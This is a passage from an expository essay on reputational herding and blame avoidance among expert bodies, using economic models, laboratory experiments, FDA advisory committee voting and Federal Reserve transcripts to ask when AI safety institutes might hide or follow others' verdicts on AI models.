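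The paper's most surprising result is that an expert may stop certifying a project when effort becomes easier for the client who carries it out, even though the client then works harder and the project is more likely to succeed. This happens because a failure is harder to blame on a careless client. Suppose able experts' assessments are right 90 per cent of the time and other experts' 60 per cent, and the expert starts with a reputation of 0.50. A success raises it to 0.60 however hard the client worked. A failure lowers it to 0.44 if the client's effort gave a sound project a 50 per cent chance of success, but to 0.29 if it gave a 90 per cent chance. By the same logic, a safety body would have more to fear from clearing an AI model for a careful developer than for a sloppy one, because an accident would be stronger evidence that its own tests were poor.

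Occasional outside evidence about the expert eventually ends the silence, but slowly. If an outside report arrives with a small probability ε in each period, the average wait for the expert's first tested project is at least 1/ε periods, or at least 50 periods when the probability is 2 per cent. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, experts also cannot forge a certificate after a bad assessment, so it explains excessive caution but not reckless clearances.

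Most AI safety bodies cannot block a release, so people will usually use an AI model whether or not one of them warns against it. These bodies can therefore avoid having their judgement tested only by publishing nothing or by hedging their findings so heavily that no outcome could contradict them. If a developer fixes a fault because of a warning, the model does no harm and the warning looks like a false alarm.

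A body can also stay ignorant. *The Consequences of Endogenizing Information* (Swank and Visser, 2006) studies two agents who decide one after the other and must each spend resources to gather evidence. The problem is then free-riding rather than herding, because the second agent has less reason to gather its own evidence. In the AI case, B would have no bad result to hide because it had never run the tests properly.

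### Lopsided blame

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the audience lowers its opinion of B only as far as the evidence justifies, but ministers, newspapers and voters may be less careful. The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about escaping blame than claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. One tactic he describes is to "circle the wagons", or spread the blame over as many people as possible. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) extends the argument to public organisations. Hood lists following the herd as one way of limiting blame, along with sticking to rigid protocols and refusing to offer a service that might go wrong.

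An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Other institutes have said that an AI model is safe, and B must decide whether to contradict them. B gets 10 units of blame for being wrong alone, 2 units of blame for being wrong with the others, 1 unit of credit for being right alone, and nothing for being right with the others. If *u* is the probability B assigns to the AI model being unsafe, dissent brings *u* − 10(1 − *u*) on average and agreement brings −2*u*. B does better by dissenting only when *u* is above 10/13, or about 77 per cent. If both errors brought equal blame and being right alone earned no credit, B would dissent whenever *u* was above 50 per cent.

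The general threshold is the cost of being wrong alone, divided by the sum of that cost, the cost of being wrong together and the reward for being right alone. Small changes in who gets blamed can therefore reverse B's bias:

| Situation | Wrong alone | Wrong together | Right alone | Belief in danger above which B dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | −10 | −2 | +1 | 77% |
| Both errors cost the same, and being right alone earns nothing | −10 | −10 | 0 | 50% |
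| After a scandal, critics punish missed dangers severely even if everyone missed them | −10 | −30 | +1 | 24% |
| A lone correct warning earns great credit | −10 | −2 | +20 | 31% |
| A warning blocks the release, and the truth then comes out one time in ten | −1 on average | −2 | +0.1 on average | 32% |

In the last case, B becomes more willing to warn because it will rarely be held responsible for a false alarm. A regulator with the power to block might therefore be too cautious in circumstances where a body that can only publish is too reluctant to warn.

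The direction of the bias also depends on what the other institutes have said. If they had warned about an AI model, B would be wrong alone if it cleared the model and the model went on to hurt people. If the penalty for that were 50 units, and the other two figures stayed at 2 and 1, B would have to be 94 per cent sure that the model was safe before contradicting them.

If missing a danger does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the public would want a warning whenever the chance of danger was above 20 per cent, so an unbiased threshold of 50 per cent would be too high. Suppose the chance of danger is 30 per cent. The public would want a warning, but if B wants a record of correct predictions, it will clear the AI model, because clearing it gives B a 70 per cent chance of looking competent. Earlier theory had found that letting people see the consequences of an expert's decision could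 only improve the decision. *Costly transparency*, by Fox and Van Weelden, shows that it can make the decision worse when one error is much more harmful than the other, because the expert tries to be right as often as possible instead of trying to avoid the worst outcome.

### Individual votes and joint decisions

Publishing each judge's verdict to make judges accountable can backfire. Prat (2005) shows how in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, by distinguishing information about an expert's actions from information about their consequences.

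In Prat's example, an expert is equally likely to be good or bad, and the two possible states of the world, here called "dangerous" and "safe", are also equally likely. A bad expert's evidence is a coin toss. A good expert always recognises a dangerous AI model but does no better than a coin toss on a safe one, so finding danger is a sign of ability. An expert's reputation is the probability the audience assigns to the expert being good. If the audience sees the verdict and expects honesty, an expert who warns will have a reputation of 2/3 if the AI model is dangerous and 1/2 if it is safe. An expert who clears it will have a reputation of zero if it is dangerous and 1/2 if it is safe. Warning is never worse for the expert's reputation and sometimes better, so every expert warns. The verdict then carries no information and is right only half the time.

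If the audience instead learns only whether the expert's decision was right, success brings a reputation of 3/5 and failure 2/5, so the expert does best by following the evidence. Decisions are then right 5/8 of the time, and the audience also learns something about which experts are good. Hiding the decision helps only when one kind of finding is a much better sign of ability than the other. Prat also finds that revealing an expert's decisions is worth more when people can also see the consequences.

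Prat's model has one expert, and it would be difficult to hide what a lone safety body said. A committee can more easily hide what each member said by announcing a joint decision and keeping the votes secret. Gilat Levy's *Decision Making in Committees* (2007) compares secret and public voting when members want to look able. With secret votes, members lean towards the outcome the voting rule favours. If releasing an AI model needed four votes out of five, for example, they would vote against release more often than their evidence justified. With public votes, a member can show confidence by going against the expected outcome, so proposals that need a large majority pass more often. Neither arrangement is always better, but Levy finds that secrecy with a suitable voting rule can lead to better decisions than openness.

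Committee members still face pressure to agree when their votes are secret. In a 2007 model by Visser and Swank, which Valsecchi describes, members compare their evidence in private and then vote, and outsiders see the decision. An able member's evidence is always right, while anyone else's is no better than a guess. Suppose there are two members, each with a 0.50 chance of being able. Outsiders would lower that estimate to 0.33 for each member if they learned that the evidence conflicted, and raise it to 0.60 if they learned that it matched. Both members would therefore rather settle their differences in private and appear united.

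The committee members in Visser and Swank's model do care about making a good decision, but concern for their reputations can still distort it. It pushes them towards the choice that looked less likely beforehand, because a committee would need strong evidence to make that choice and so appears well informed. If some members care much more about their reputations than others do, members also begin to manipulate what they tell each other in private. B might then hide its bad result from A as well as from the public.

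## Laboratory experiments on reputation and shared blame

Outsiders rarely know what evidence a real institution chose to ignore. In a laboratory, economists can supply the evidence themselves, often as coloured balls drawn from an urn, and compare what people saw with what they reported. They can also pay people for appearing competent and see whether the reports change.

The case for reputational herding depends on three claims: people distort what they report in order to look able, they copy others for that reason and not out of habit, and their audience judges an error less harshly when several people made it. The experiments support the first claim much better than the second, and give only indirect evidence on the third.

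### Hiding evidence to look able

Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2009), in *Career concerns incentives*, tested the model on which most of this theory is based. In that model, people work harder because employers may mistake effort for talent. Koch and colleagues found that the wish to impress employers did create an incentive to work, although participants needed time to stop making mistakes. Employers may benefit from the extra effort, but not from a distorted report.

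In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) tested misreporting in what they describe as the first experiment on the basic building block of Scharfstein and Stein's model. The 94 participants, at Bocconi University in Milan, played 64 rounds as either a reporter or an evaluator. In each round, the reporter received a ball whose shell and hidden core were each blue or orange. The ball came from one of two urns, and neither player knew which. In the informative urn the shell always matched the core, while in the other it revealed nothing about the core. After the reporter named a colour, the evaluator saw the core and estimated the chance that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned that percentage of a euro.

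Everyone knew that blue cores were more common. When 60 per cent of cores were blue, an orange shell meant that the core was orange two times in three, so an honest report could make a reporter look well informed. When 80 per cent were blue, the core under an orange shell was still more likely to be blue, so a reporter who wanted to look well informed should have said "blue" whatever the shell. Experienced reporters planned to be honest 49 per cent of the time in the first case and 37 per cent in the second. This difference supports the prediction that experts are more likely to hide a surprising result when the audience already has a firm opinion.

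The theory is worse at explaining how much people lied. In the 60 per cent case, a reporter with an orange shell would have earned about 2 cents more by telling the truth, yet reporters usually planned to hide the shell. About 41 per cent of reporters mostly hid orange shells in both cases, and 30 per cent were mostly honest in both. Only 15 per cent changed their behaviour as the theory predicts. Reporters learned to be honest in the 60 per cent case when a computer that believed every report replaced the human evaluators. Some may therefore have lied because they doubted that a human audience would give them credit for telling the truth.

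### Copying without a reputation to protect

The reporters in Milan had no other expert to copy, but the 90 students in Heidelberg studied in *Reputational Herding in Financial Markets* (Roider and Voskort, 2016) did. Three investors chose in turn between two assets, one worth 10 points and the other worthless. Each had a private signal and could see the earlier choices. On average, half of the investors were "good", with signals that were right 90 per cent of the time, and the rest had signals no better than a coin toss. Investors did not know which kind they were.

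In the first round, investors earned only what they made from trading. In the second, 30 of the students became employers. Six of them bid for each investor after learning what everyone had bought and which asset had paid off. The highest bidder paid the investor the amount of the bid and received 20 points if the investor was good.

The important case is a third investor whose signal contradicts two earlier investors who agreed. Prices rose with demand, so the popular asset cost 9.3 points but was worth only 7 on average. Copying the earlier investors therefore lost an average of 2.3 points in trading. In the round with employers, though, copying should have raised the investor's expected wage by 3.8 points, for a net gain of 1.5.

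In this position, 44 per cent of decisions followed the crowd in the round without employers and 42 per cent in the round with them. Among the 60 students who invested in both rounds, the number of such decisions fell from 57 out of 120 to 50. Pay for perceived ability had no detectable effect on copying, and Roider and Voskort attribute the copying to simple imitation. In the first round, the first investor's choice influenced the third investor about twice as much as the second investor's did.

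Imitation of this kind is a fifth reason why judges might agree, and it complicates the test of hiding Institute A's verdict from Institute B. If B then stopped agreeing with A, it might have agreed earlier to protect its reputation or just out of habit. Publishing who gave which verdict would be more informative, because people who imitate out of habit do so even without an audience.

There are reasons not to read too much into the missing effect of reputation, however. A point was worth 20 euro cents, so even in theory an investor gained only about 30 cents by herding. The first two investors also ignored their own signals fairly often, which made their agreement weaker evidence than the theory assumes. A third investor who realised this would have lost money by copying them, even after counting the higher wage. Everyone also played the round without employers first, then filled in an identical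 decision sheet with a copy of their earlier answers in front of them, which may have encouraged them to repeat themselves. Finally, safety bodies don't face a rising price when they follow another institute's verdict, as investors do when they buy a popular asset.

### Are shared errors forgiven?

The employers' bids in Heidelberg bear more directly on Scharfstein and Stein's central argument. They show how the reputation of a third investor who had been wrong varied with the number of others who had made the same choice. The averages below combine the figures that Roider and Voskort report separately for two groups of employers.

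| The third investor's choice | Average offer if wrong (points) | Average offer if right (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as both earlier investors | 3.40 | 9.42 |
| Same as the second investor only | 2.98 | 10.12 |
| Same as the first investor only | 2.45 | 10.81 |
| Different from both | 1.69 | 9.98 |

On average, employers offered investors who were wrong alone half as much as those who were wrong along with both of the others. Being right alone did not reduce offers. Given these offers, a third investor who cared only about the average offer would contradict the other two when more than 54 per cent sure that they were wrong. This bias towards agreement is mild compared with the 88 per cent threshold in the worked example of Scharfstein and Stein's model. There were only 30 employers and their offers varied a great deal, so the differences between average offers are suggestive at best.

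The reason for the leniency also differs from the one in Scharfstein and Stein's model. In Heidelberg, investors' signals went wrong independently, so a shared error was no sign of shared ability. But employers could suspect that a third investor who agreed with the other two had copied them, in which case the failure revealed little about the investor's own signal. If everyone had behaved as the theory predicts, employers should have offered 10 points after a failure in which the third investor had agreed with the other two, and 3.33 after any other failure. Given how much the students actually copied, the best offers would have been 5.83 and 4.69. Employers actually offered 3.40 and an average of 2.37, a gap of 1.03 points, which is close to the 1.14-point gap between the best offers.

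The evaluators in Milan also judged conventional errors less harshly. When 60 per cent of cores were blue, a reporter who wrongly said "blue" received an average rating of 35 out of 100, while one who wrongly said "orange" received 15. A correct "blue" received 54 and a correct "orange" 59. The ratings for errors fit Keynes's point about investors, that failing conventionally does less damage to a reputation, but unconventional success did these reporters no harm.

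Meloso and colleagues show that a rational evaluator would make the same distinction. If a report of "orange" is mistaken, the ball must have come from the uninformative urn, because the rules did not allow anyone to report orange falsely. But a reporter who mistakenly says "blue" may have seen orange, the right colour, and hidden it, so a reporter who hid the evidence gets the benefit of the doubt.

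In both experiments, the audience earned money by judging ability accurately, and nobody suffered from the experts' mistakes. People hurt by an AI model that several institutes cleared may care less about who was competent than about who should be held accountable. The bids and ratings therefore can't show whether the public is less angry with each institute when all of them missed a danger, or whether officials feel less responsible when they decide alongside others. Testing for the lopsided blame that Weaver and Hood describe would require an experiment in which the experts' mistakes harmed the audience.

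### Committees under observation

When committee members know how good their own evidence is, being observed can make them too stubborn rather than too compliant. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, put 132 students in Zurich into groups of two voters and an observer. The voters had to decide whether a jar was blue or red. On average, a quarter of voters learned the true colour. The rest received a ball that matched the jar 55 per cent of the time. The voters took a straw poll, chatted for 90 seconds and then voted, and the group chose red only if both voted for it. The observer then learned the true colour and estimated how likely each voter was to be well informed. Voters earned more when the observer's estimate was higher.

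Under secrecy, the observer saw only the group's decision, and 92 per cent of voters told their partner how good their information was, almost always honestly. When the observer could read the chat, only half did so, and about half of those who claimed to be well informed were lying. Voters also became less willing to change their minds. Under secrecy, all poorly informed voters switched when their partner reported the opposite colour and claimed to be certain. Under full observation, fewer than half did, because switching would have shown the observer that their first answer was a guess.

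Groups made the wrong decision 27 per cent of the time under secrecy and 33 per cent under full observation. Judging by the standard errors, that difference could be due to chance, but the changes for each colour are much clearer. Observation raised the error rate from 26 to 51 per cent when the jar was red and lowered it from 28 to 16 per cent when the jar was blue. A decision for red required unanimity, which stubborn voters seldom reach. If a panel could block an AI model only by a unanimous vote, the same behaviour would let more dangerous models through and stop fewer harmless ones. Requiring unanimity for release would have the opposite effect.

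A compromise would be to publish the votes but keep the discussion private. This worked less well than secrecy, although Fehrler and Hughes had expected it to work equally well. Groups were wrong 46 per cent of the time when the jar was red, almost as often as under full observation. In the straw poll, nearly a fifth of the well-informed voters misled their partners about the colour. This did them no harm, because the observer judged each voter on his or her own vote, and a partner who voted wrongly made them stand out.

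Public votes look better when members can gain from the wrong decision. Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2022), in *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, had 216 undergraduates in Bologna vote in committees of three on whether the correct colour was blue or yellow. On average, half of them knew the answer and the others knew nothing. Each member received 10 points if the group decided correctly, plus a private bonus if the group chose the colour assigned to that member, whether or not it was correct. Members could abstain, which is sensible for someone who doesn't know the answer but whose colleagues may.

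With a private bonus of 14 points, committees were right 66 per cent of the time when voting was secret and 78 per cent when it was public. Most of the improvement came from informed members whose evidence went against their interests. They voted for the right answer 41 per cent of the time in secret and 79 per cent in public. With a private bonus of only 1 point, public voting did not improve decisions, and 22 per cent of uninformed members abstained, compared with 50 per cent under secret voting. Over all the rounds, the quality of decisions did not differ significantly between the two, but in the last five, when members had more experience, secret committees were right 89 per cent of the time and public ones 77 per cent.

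However, Mattozzi and Nakaguma's experiment had no audience. They represented reputation by awarding 9 points for a correct vote under "public" voting and 1 point under "secret" voting. Their results show how people respond to a larger reward for being right. That reward would be a fair substitute for publicity only if real audiences rewarded accuracy alone, and the other experiments suggest that audiences also consider whether an error was conventional and how confident the expert sounded.

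*Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them* (Renes and Visser, 2024) reports the clearest failure of the theory. It tested Visser and Swank's model of committees that hide their disagreements. Committees could approve or reject a risky project. When the evidence conflicted, rejection was the better choice, but approval made the committee look well informed. Evaluators did think more highly of committees that approved. Yet committees whose pay depended on the evaluators' opinion approved projects on conflicting evidence no more often than other committees.

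In some groups, members could also tell the evaluators how confident they were. About half the members let their statements depend on the evidence they had seen, even though those concerned about their reputations had reason to claim confidence whatever the evidence. Evaluators learned considerably more about ability from decisions and statements together than from decisions alone. In both this experiment and the Zurich one, people were more candid than self-interest would predict. This is encouraging for safety bodies, whose reports usually contain much more than a verdict.

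Renes and Visser also describe an experiment by Fehrler and Janas that compares consulting experts one at a time with handing the decision to the group. Experts gathered better information when consulted separately, but groups were better at combining the information they had. A government that relies on several institutes has to make a similar choice.

### Students, small stakes and quick answers

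The sums at stake in these experiments were tiny. The 9-point reward for a correct public vote in Bologna was worth 9 cents. In Zurich, poorly informed voters who changed their minds in front of the observer lost an average of 0.65 Swiss francs, which may be why so many did it. An official who contradicts a minister may be risking a career. So when an experiment with such small stakes finds no effect of reputation, as in Heidelberg, we learn little about what people would do under serious pressure. An effect that appears for a few cents is more impressive, unless participants were just confused by an unfamiliar game.

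Officials know their work far better than students know a game with urns, so they should be less confused. They also have professional standards and colleagues who check their reports, which may discourage them from hiding evidence. But officials carry their reputations from case to case, whereas the students in Zurich changed partners every round, so a voter who misled a partner rarely faced consequences.

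The audiences were also unusually generous. On average, observers in Zurich put the chance that a voter was well informed at between 36 and 42 per cent, depending on what they could see, when the true figure was 25 per cent. They still gave some credit to voters whose mistakes proved they had been guessing. Fehrler and Hughes suggest that the observers may have been reluctant to cut another participant's pay. Legislators questioning the head of an agency after an accident are unlikely to be as generous.

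Most of these experiments also revealed the right answer within minutes. In Bocconi University's *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable*, Nunnari advises evaluators to judge experts by how accurate they prove, because that gives the experts a reason to report honestly. This advice is hard to follow when a warning concerns an accident that may be years away, or one that the warning itself prevents. Evaluators in Renes and Visser's experiment were closer to this situation, since they rated committees without learning whether the project was good. They relied on what the committee had decided and, where they could, on how confident its members said they were.

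## Two rule changes that tested expert committees

Changes to committee rules let researchers study real experts, who have more at stake than students drawing balls from urns in laboratory experiments. In 2007, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped its outside advisers from hearing one another's votes before casting their own. In 1993, members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that the public could eventually read what they had said in private meetings.

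When an institution changes its rules for reasons unrelated to research, researchers can compare behaviour before and after. Economists call this a natural experiment. The two rule changes here are close to the tests proposed earlier for Institutes A and B. The FDA stopped committee members from seeing each other's votes before casting their own, which is like hiding A's verdict from B. The Federal Reserve made public who had said what in its meetings.

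### How the FDA's advisers voted

The FDA decides which new medicines companies may sell in the United States. When the evidence is hard to interpret or a drug is controversial, it can consult an advisory committee, which usually has 11 members, most of them doctors and scientists. The members question the company and FDA staff in public for a day, then vote on matters such as whether the drug is safe enough to approve. The FDA can ignore the result, but it follows the advice about 70 per cent of the time, according to Urfalino and Costa's *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees* (2010).

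Until the summer of 2007, members voted aloud one at a time, in seating order, and gave their reasons as they voted. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member called on to vote said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." The manufacturer, Merck, withdrew Vioxx in 2004, and critics accused the FDA of missing the drug's risks.

Since August 2007, all members have voted at the same time, first by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons. Each then states their vote for the record and can explain it. The FDA said it was worried that early votes might create "momentum" and sway later ones, perhaps without the later voters noticing. It added that a passionate audience might make this worse.

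The votes remained public. Urfalino and Costa found no sign that anyone had seriously considered a secret ballot, even among the FDA's critics, who suspected that some members were too close to drug companies. Around this time, the FDA also tightened the limits on members with financial ties to the industry, and by separating the vote from the explanation, it stopped members from reinterpreting the question as they answered it. Comparing votes from before and after 2007 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of hiding earlier votes.

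### How many votes were copied?

A committee may vote unanimously because a drug is obviously good or because members copy each other. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, tried to separate these explanations using 10,466 votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. Committees were unanimous on 48 per cent of questions when members voted in turn, and on 29 per cent when they voted simultaneously. After allowing for differences between drugs and between members, Newham and Midjord found that a vote was about 6 percentage points more likely to match the one before it when members voted in turn than when they voted simultaneously.

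These patterns suggest copying but do not prove it, so Newham and Midjord built a model of how each vote comes about:

1. Everyone starts with the same estimate of the chance that "yes" is the right answer.
2. Each member then forms a private view of the evidence, which points the wrong way about 20 per cent of the time.
3. Each member has a standard of proof. The average member votes "yes" only if the chance that "yes" is right is above 58 per cent.
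4. Some members rely only on the starting estimate and their own view. Others, whom Newham and Midjord call herd types, also take account of the votes they have just heard.

Simultaneous votes show how well informed and how cautious members are when nobody can copy. Combined with this, the order of "yes" and "no" votes under the old rule shows that about half of members (48 per cent) were herd types.

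Suppose the starting odds are even and the first member votes "yes". Under the average estimates, that vote raises the chance that "yes" is right to about 84 per cent. Without that vote, the second member would vote "yes" only if her own evidence put the chance above 58 per cent. If she is a herd type, she will now vote "yes" as long as her own evidence alone puts it above 21 per cent. If her evidence put it at 40 per cent, for example, she would vote "no" by herself but "yes" after hearing her colleague.

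Newham and Midjord count a vote as a herd vote only if the member reversed it because of earlier votes. By simulating the same members under both rules, they estimate that about 9 per cent of votes cast in turn were herd votes. Their earlier paper, *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (2018), put the share at about 8 per cent, since 46 per cent of members took account of earlier votes and 17 per cent of those changed their vote as a result. About half the members were willing to vote against their own assessment, but most of them seldom had to, because their evidence usually agreed with the votes they had heard.

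A small share of copied votes can still make a committee look much more united than it is. With even starting odds, the simulated committees were unanimous 25 per cent of the time when members voted in turn and 9 per cent when they voted at the same time. Voting in turn also pooled the members' evidence less well, which Newham and Midjord attribute to rare but damaging herds in the wrong direction. The gap was especially large when members' own evidence was weak.

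Temporary members, whom the FDA brings in for a particular meeting, were more likely to be herd types than regular members (55 per cent versus 38 per cent). They may have had good reason to follow, since regular members were better informed on average. But newcomers might also worry more about looking foolish. The model can't distinguish these explanations because it assumes that members want only to give the right answer, and that a herd type who goes along with her colleagues does so because they have changed her mind.

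### What happened to the discussion

Members also talk for hours before they vote, and the new rule may have changed what they talked about. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, published in *Management Science*, covers 563 FDA meetings and 1,091 questions between 1999 and 2016. It also reports a fall in unanimity, from about 45 per cent of questions to 26 per cent. After allowing for differences in the products, the questions and the committees' membership, the estimated fall is smaller, from 44.5 to 32.1 per cent.

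Its explanation is that a member who votes late can learn what colleagues think just by waiting for their votes, while a member who votes at the same time as everyone else must ask them beforehand. This resembles the free-riding that Swank and Visser predicted among agents who decide one after another.

The study measured how broad each discussion was with software that places words with similar meanings close together, then calculated how widely the words in each transcript were spread. The spread jumped after the rule change. The share of all questions that members addressed to one another also rose, from 8.0 to 9.9 per cent, and speaking time became more equal.

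Broader discussion accounted for 52.5 per cent of the fall in unanimity. Once the study allowed for it, the remaining effect of the voting rule was no longer statistically significant. Copying may still have contributed, because the remaining effect was nearly as large as the part that discussion explained and was imprecisely estimated. Nobody assigned committees to have broad or narrow discussions, so some other change after 2007 could have both widened the discussion and divided the votes.

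This finding also complicates Newham and Midjord's estimate. They use simultaneous votes to estimate how good members' evidence is, and assume it was equally good under the old rule. If members learned more from one another after 2007, that assumption is wrong, though it's hard to say whether the true share of herd votes is above or below 9 per cent.

Some of the new questions may have had little to do with the drug. A member who has to vote without hearing the others risks being the only one on the losing side, and can reduce that risk by first finding out what her colleagues think. The study lists not knowing how others will vote as one disadvantage of staying quiet. Members could therefore have talked more to protect their reputations as well as to get the decision right.

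### Were the decisions better?

The same study looked at what happened to drugs after a committee recommended them and the FDA approved them. A boxed warning is the FDA's most serious label warning.

| What happened to the drug later | Recommended under voting in turn | Recommended under voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
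| Received a boxed warning after approval | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Had an existing boxed warning strengthened | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

Committees did not achieve this by turning down more drugs. They recommended 67 per cent for approval before the change and 72 per cent after it.

The fall in new boxed warnings is too large to be due to chance, but the difference in withdrawals rests on 11 drugs and could easily be. All the committees changed their voting rule on the same day, so there is no control group, and the years before and after the Vioxx scandal differed in many other ways. In these raw figures, the older drugs had also been on the market longer, which gave problems more time to emerge. The results fit the idea that simultaneous voting led to better advice, but they are weak evidence that the voting rule was the cause.

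### Late speakers and shared learning

In *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, Broniatowski and Magee studied non-unanimous votes by the FDA panel on heart and circulation devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats meant they spoke later were significantly more likely to be in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or at once. When the panel voted in turn, late voters were also more often in the minority, though this effect was weaker. If members copied those who voted before them, late voters should have been in the majority more often than early ones.

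The result is weaker evidence against herding than it looks, because Broniatowski and Magee left out unanimous votes, which would include any meetings where everybody followed the first voter. But a pattern that also appears when members vote simultaneously can't be due to the order of voting. Perhaps the first people to speak decide which issues the others discuss, and the majority forms around those issues. Hiding the votes wouldn't prevent this. An AI safety institute could have a similar effect if it kept its verdict secret but still told other bodies which dangers to test for.

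Another possibility is that members have little private evidence left to suppress by the time they vote. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) models FDA meetings held between 2007 and 2020 on this assumption. In the model, members learn from the company's and the FDA's public answers, so they all hear the same new evidence. After each answer, they decide whether to keep asking or to stop and vote. Stopping saves time. Continuing might reveal something important, but a member who is already happy with the likely result risks a new answer turning her colleagues against it.

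Canen and Iaryczower estimate that most FDA committees behaved as if every member had to agree before questioning could stop, which makes it hard to silence a dissenter. Cutting questioning time generally made the advice much less accurate. They also found that members of a committee differed little in how they weighed the risks of a given drug. People with similar standards who have heard the same answers will usually vote the same way, so in this model there can be a great deal of agreement without members copying one another.

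Canen and Iaryczower's model doesn't show that copying is absent, because they assumed that members have no private evidence. Newham and Midjord's finding likewise rests on an assumption, that members do have such evidence. The two models also cover mostly different periods, and members could no longer copy votes by the start of the period Canen and Iaryczower studied.

### Why the FDA's change can't isolate reputation

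A late voter under the old rule had two reasons to follow her colleagues. She could learn something about the drug from their votes, and voting with them would protect her from blame if the drug turned out to be dangerous. The new rule removed both reasons, so the fall in unanimity fits information cascades and reputational herding equally well. It also fits the habit of imitation that Roider and Voskort found in the laboratory.

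Members' names were attached to their votes both before and after 2007, so the size of the audience does not help either. The difference between temporary and regular members also does not help, for the reasons given above.

We may still learn something about reputation from Newham and Midjord's figure. Their method detects copying from the order of the votes, whatever the motive. If some members followed the majority to protect themselves, the model would probably have classified many of them as herd types who had changed their minds. In that case, 9 per cent is a rough estimate of all copying during the vote, and the reputational part must be smaller. The estimate leaves out members who had already conformed during the discussion.

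### The Federal Reserve learns that it has an audience

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. It consists of seven governors, whom the US president nominates, and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks. All 19 take part in the discussion, but only 12 can vote at any one time. They meet about eight times a year. In the first main part of the meeting, they describe the state of the economy, mostly from prepared notes. In the second, they debate what to do about interest rates. When Alan Greenspan was chairman, he opened this debate with his own proposal, and the others had to react to it.

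Staff had recorded the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Greenspan revealed that the staff had typed up the recordings and kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to release the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members assumed it would do the same with new ones. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

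Members had always been able to hear one another, so only their audience changed. Any agreement that came from shared evidence or from learning should have stayed the same.

Most of the evidence of disagreement on this committee is in the transcripts of its debates rather than its official votes, because members who lose the argument usually vote with the chairman anyway. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) reports that between 1970 and 2008, 22 per cent of the recommendations members voiced in debate differed from the final decision, but only 7 per cent of formal votes were dissents.

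In *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* (2004), Meade and Stasavage raised the possibility that publishing records would make members with careers to protect more reluctant to disagree. In the final version, published under the same title in 2008, they tested this on 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. They found that members spoke against Greenspan's proposals less often after 1993. On VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, they added that prepared statements had replaced many of the interruptions and off-the-cuff remarks.

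Iaryczower and colleagues repeated the comparison with data from 1970 to 2008. Before the change, governors disagreed with the chairman's proposal 29 per cent of the time. Afterwards, disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points for the average governor and about 4 for the average regional president.

### New members and experienced ones

The economy also changed after 1993, and people have less to argue about in calmer times. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, dealt with this by comparing members who attended the same meetings. A member with 25 years in the Federal Reserve system has a largely settled reputation, while a newcomer's depends heavily on the next few meetings. If members were reacting to the public's opinion of them, newcomers should have changed more.

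Hansen and colleagues studied the 19 members serving when the news broke, from four years before it to four years after. They counted words, statements, questions and numbers in each person's contributions. They also used a program that sorts words into topics to measure how many subjects a member covered and how closely these matched the committee's average.

The table shows their main counts as percentages of the average before the change. The columns for newer members show how much more they changed their behaviour than colleagues with 20 more years in the system.

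| Measure | Economic discussion: all members | Economic discussion: newer members compared with older ones | Policy debate: all members | Policy debate: newer members compared with older ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% (weak evidence) | No clear difference | +30% | No clear difference |
| Separate statements | No clear change | No clear difference | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | No clear change | No clear difference | −29% | −52% |
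| Numbers quoted | +53% | +48% | +45% | +78% |

On average, members spoke for longer but less often and asked fewer questions, which suggests that the policy debate became more scripted. Editing may explain some of this change, because staff began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short interruptions. But editing would have affected old and new members alike, so it is less likely to explain the difference between them.

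The effect on newer members differed between parts of the meeting. In the economic discussion, they quoted more figures and raised a wider range of topics than before, compared with their more experienced colleagues. Hansen and colleagues take this as a sign that newer members had prepared harder. In the policy debate, where they had to respond to Greenspan, newer members spoke up less, kept to fewer topics and used less of the language that usually went with dissent, which looks like conformity.

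So the same people seem to have brought more evidence to the meeting but argued less about what to do with it. To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how far each member's choice of topics influenced what others later discussed. Newer members became more influential after 1993, especially over Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity.

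The measure does not fully support this conclusion. Members can influence the topics of a discussion without influencing the decision, and neither kind of influence shows that the decision was right. Quoting figures is also an easy way to look prepared. Still, the difference between newer and older members is some of the best evidence that experts change what they say because of who will judge them. Changes in the economy cannot easily explain this difference, because everyone on the committee faced the same changes.

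Experience isn't a perfect measure of career concerns, though, because newcomers may also have been less used to speaking in public or less sure of their views. Hansen and colleagues quote a former regional president, Lawrence Roos, as saying that a young president with a career to build and a family to feed will be more moderate in opposing the governors. He said this before the transcripts became public, which suggests that some of the pressure came from colleagues inside the Federal Reserve, who could hear dissent whether or not the transcripts were published.

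### Did less dissent mean worse decisions?

Members who fall silent may be hiding evidence or a bias. Regional presidents tended to want higher interest rates than governors did, but the gap narrowed after 1993 as presidents moved towards lower rates and governors towards higher ones. If each side had been leaning too far in its usual direction, the committee lost nothing useful when both sides stopped.

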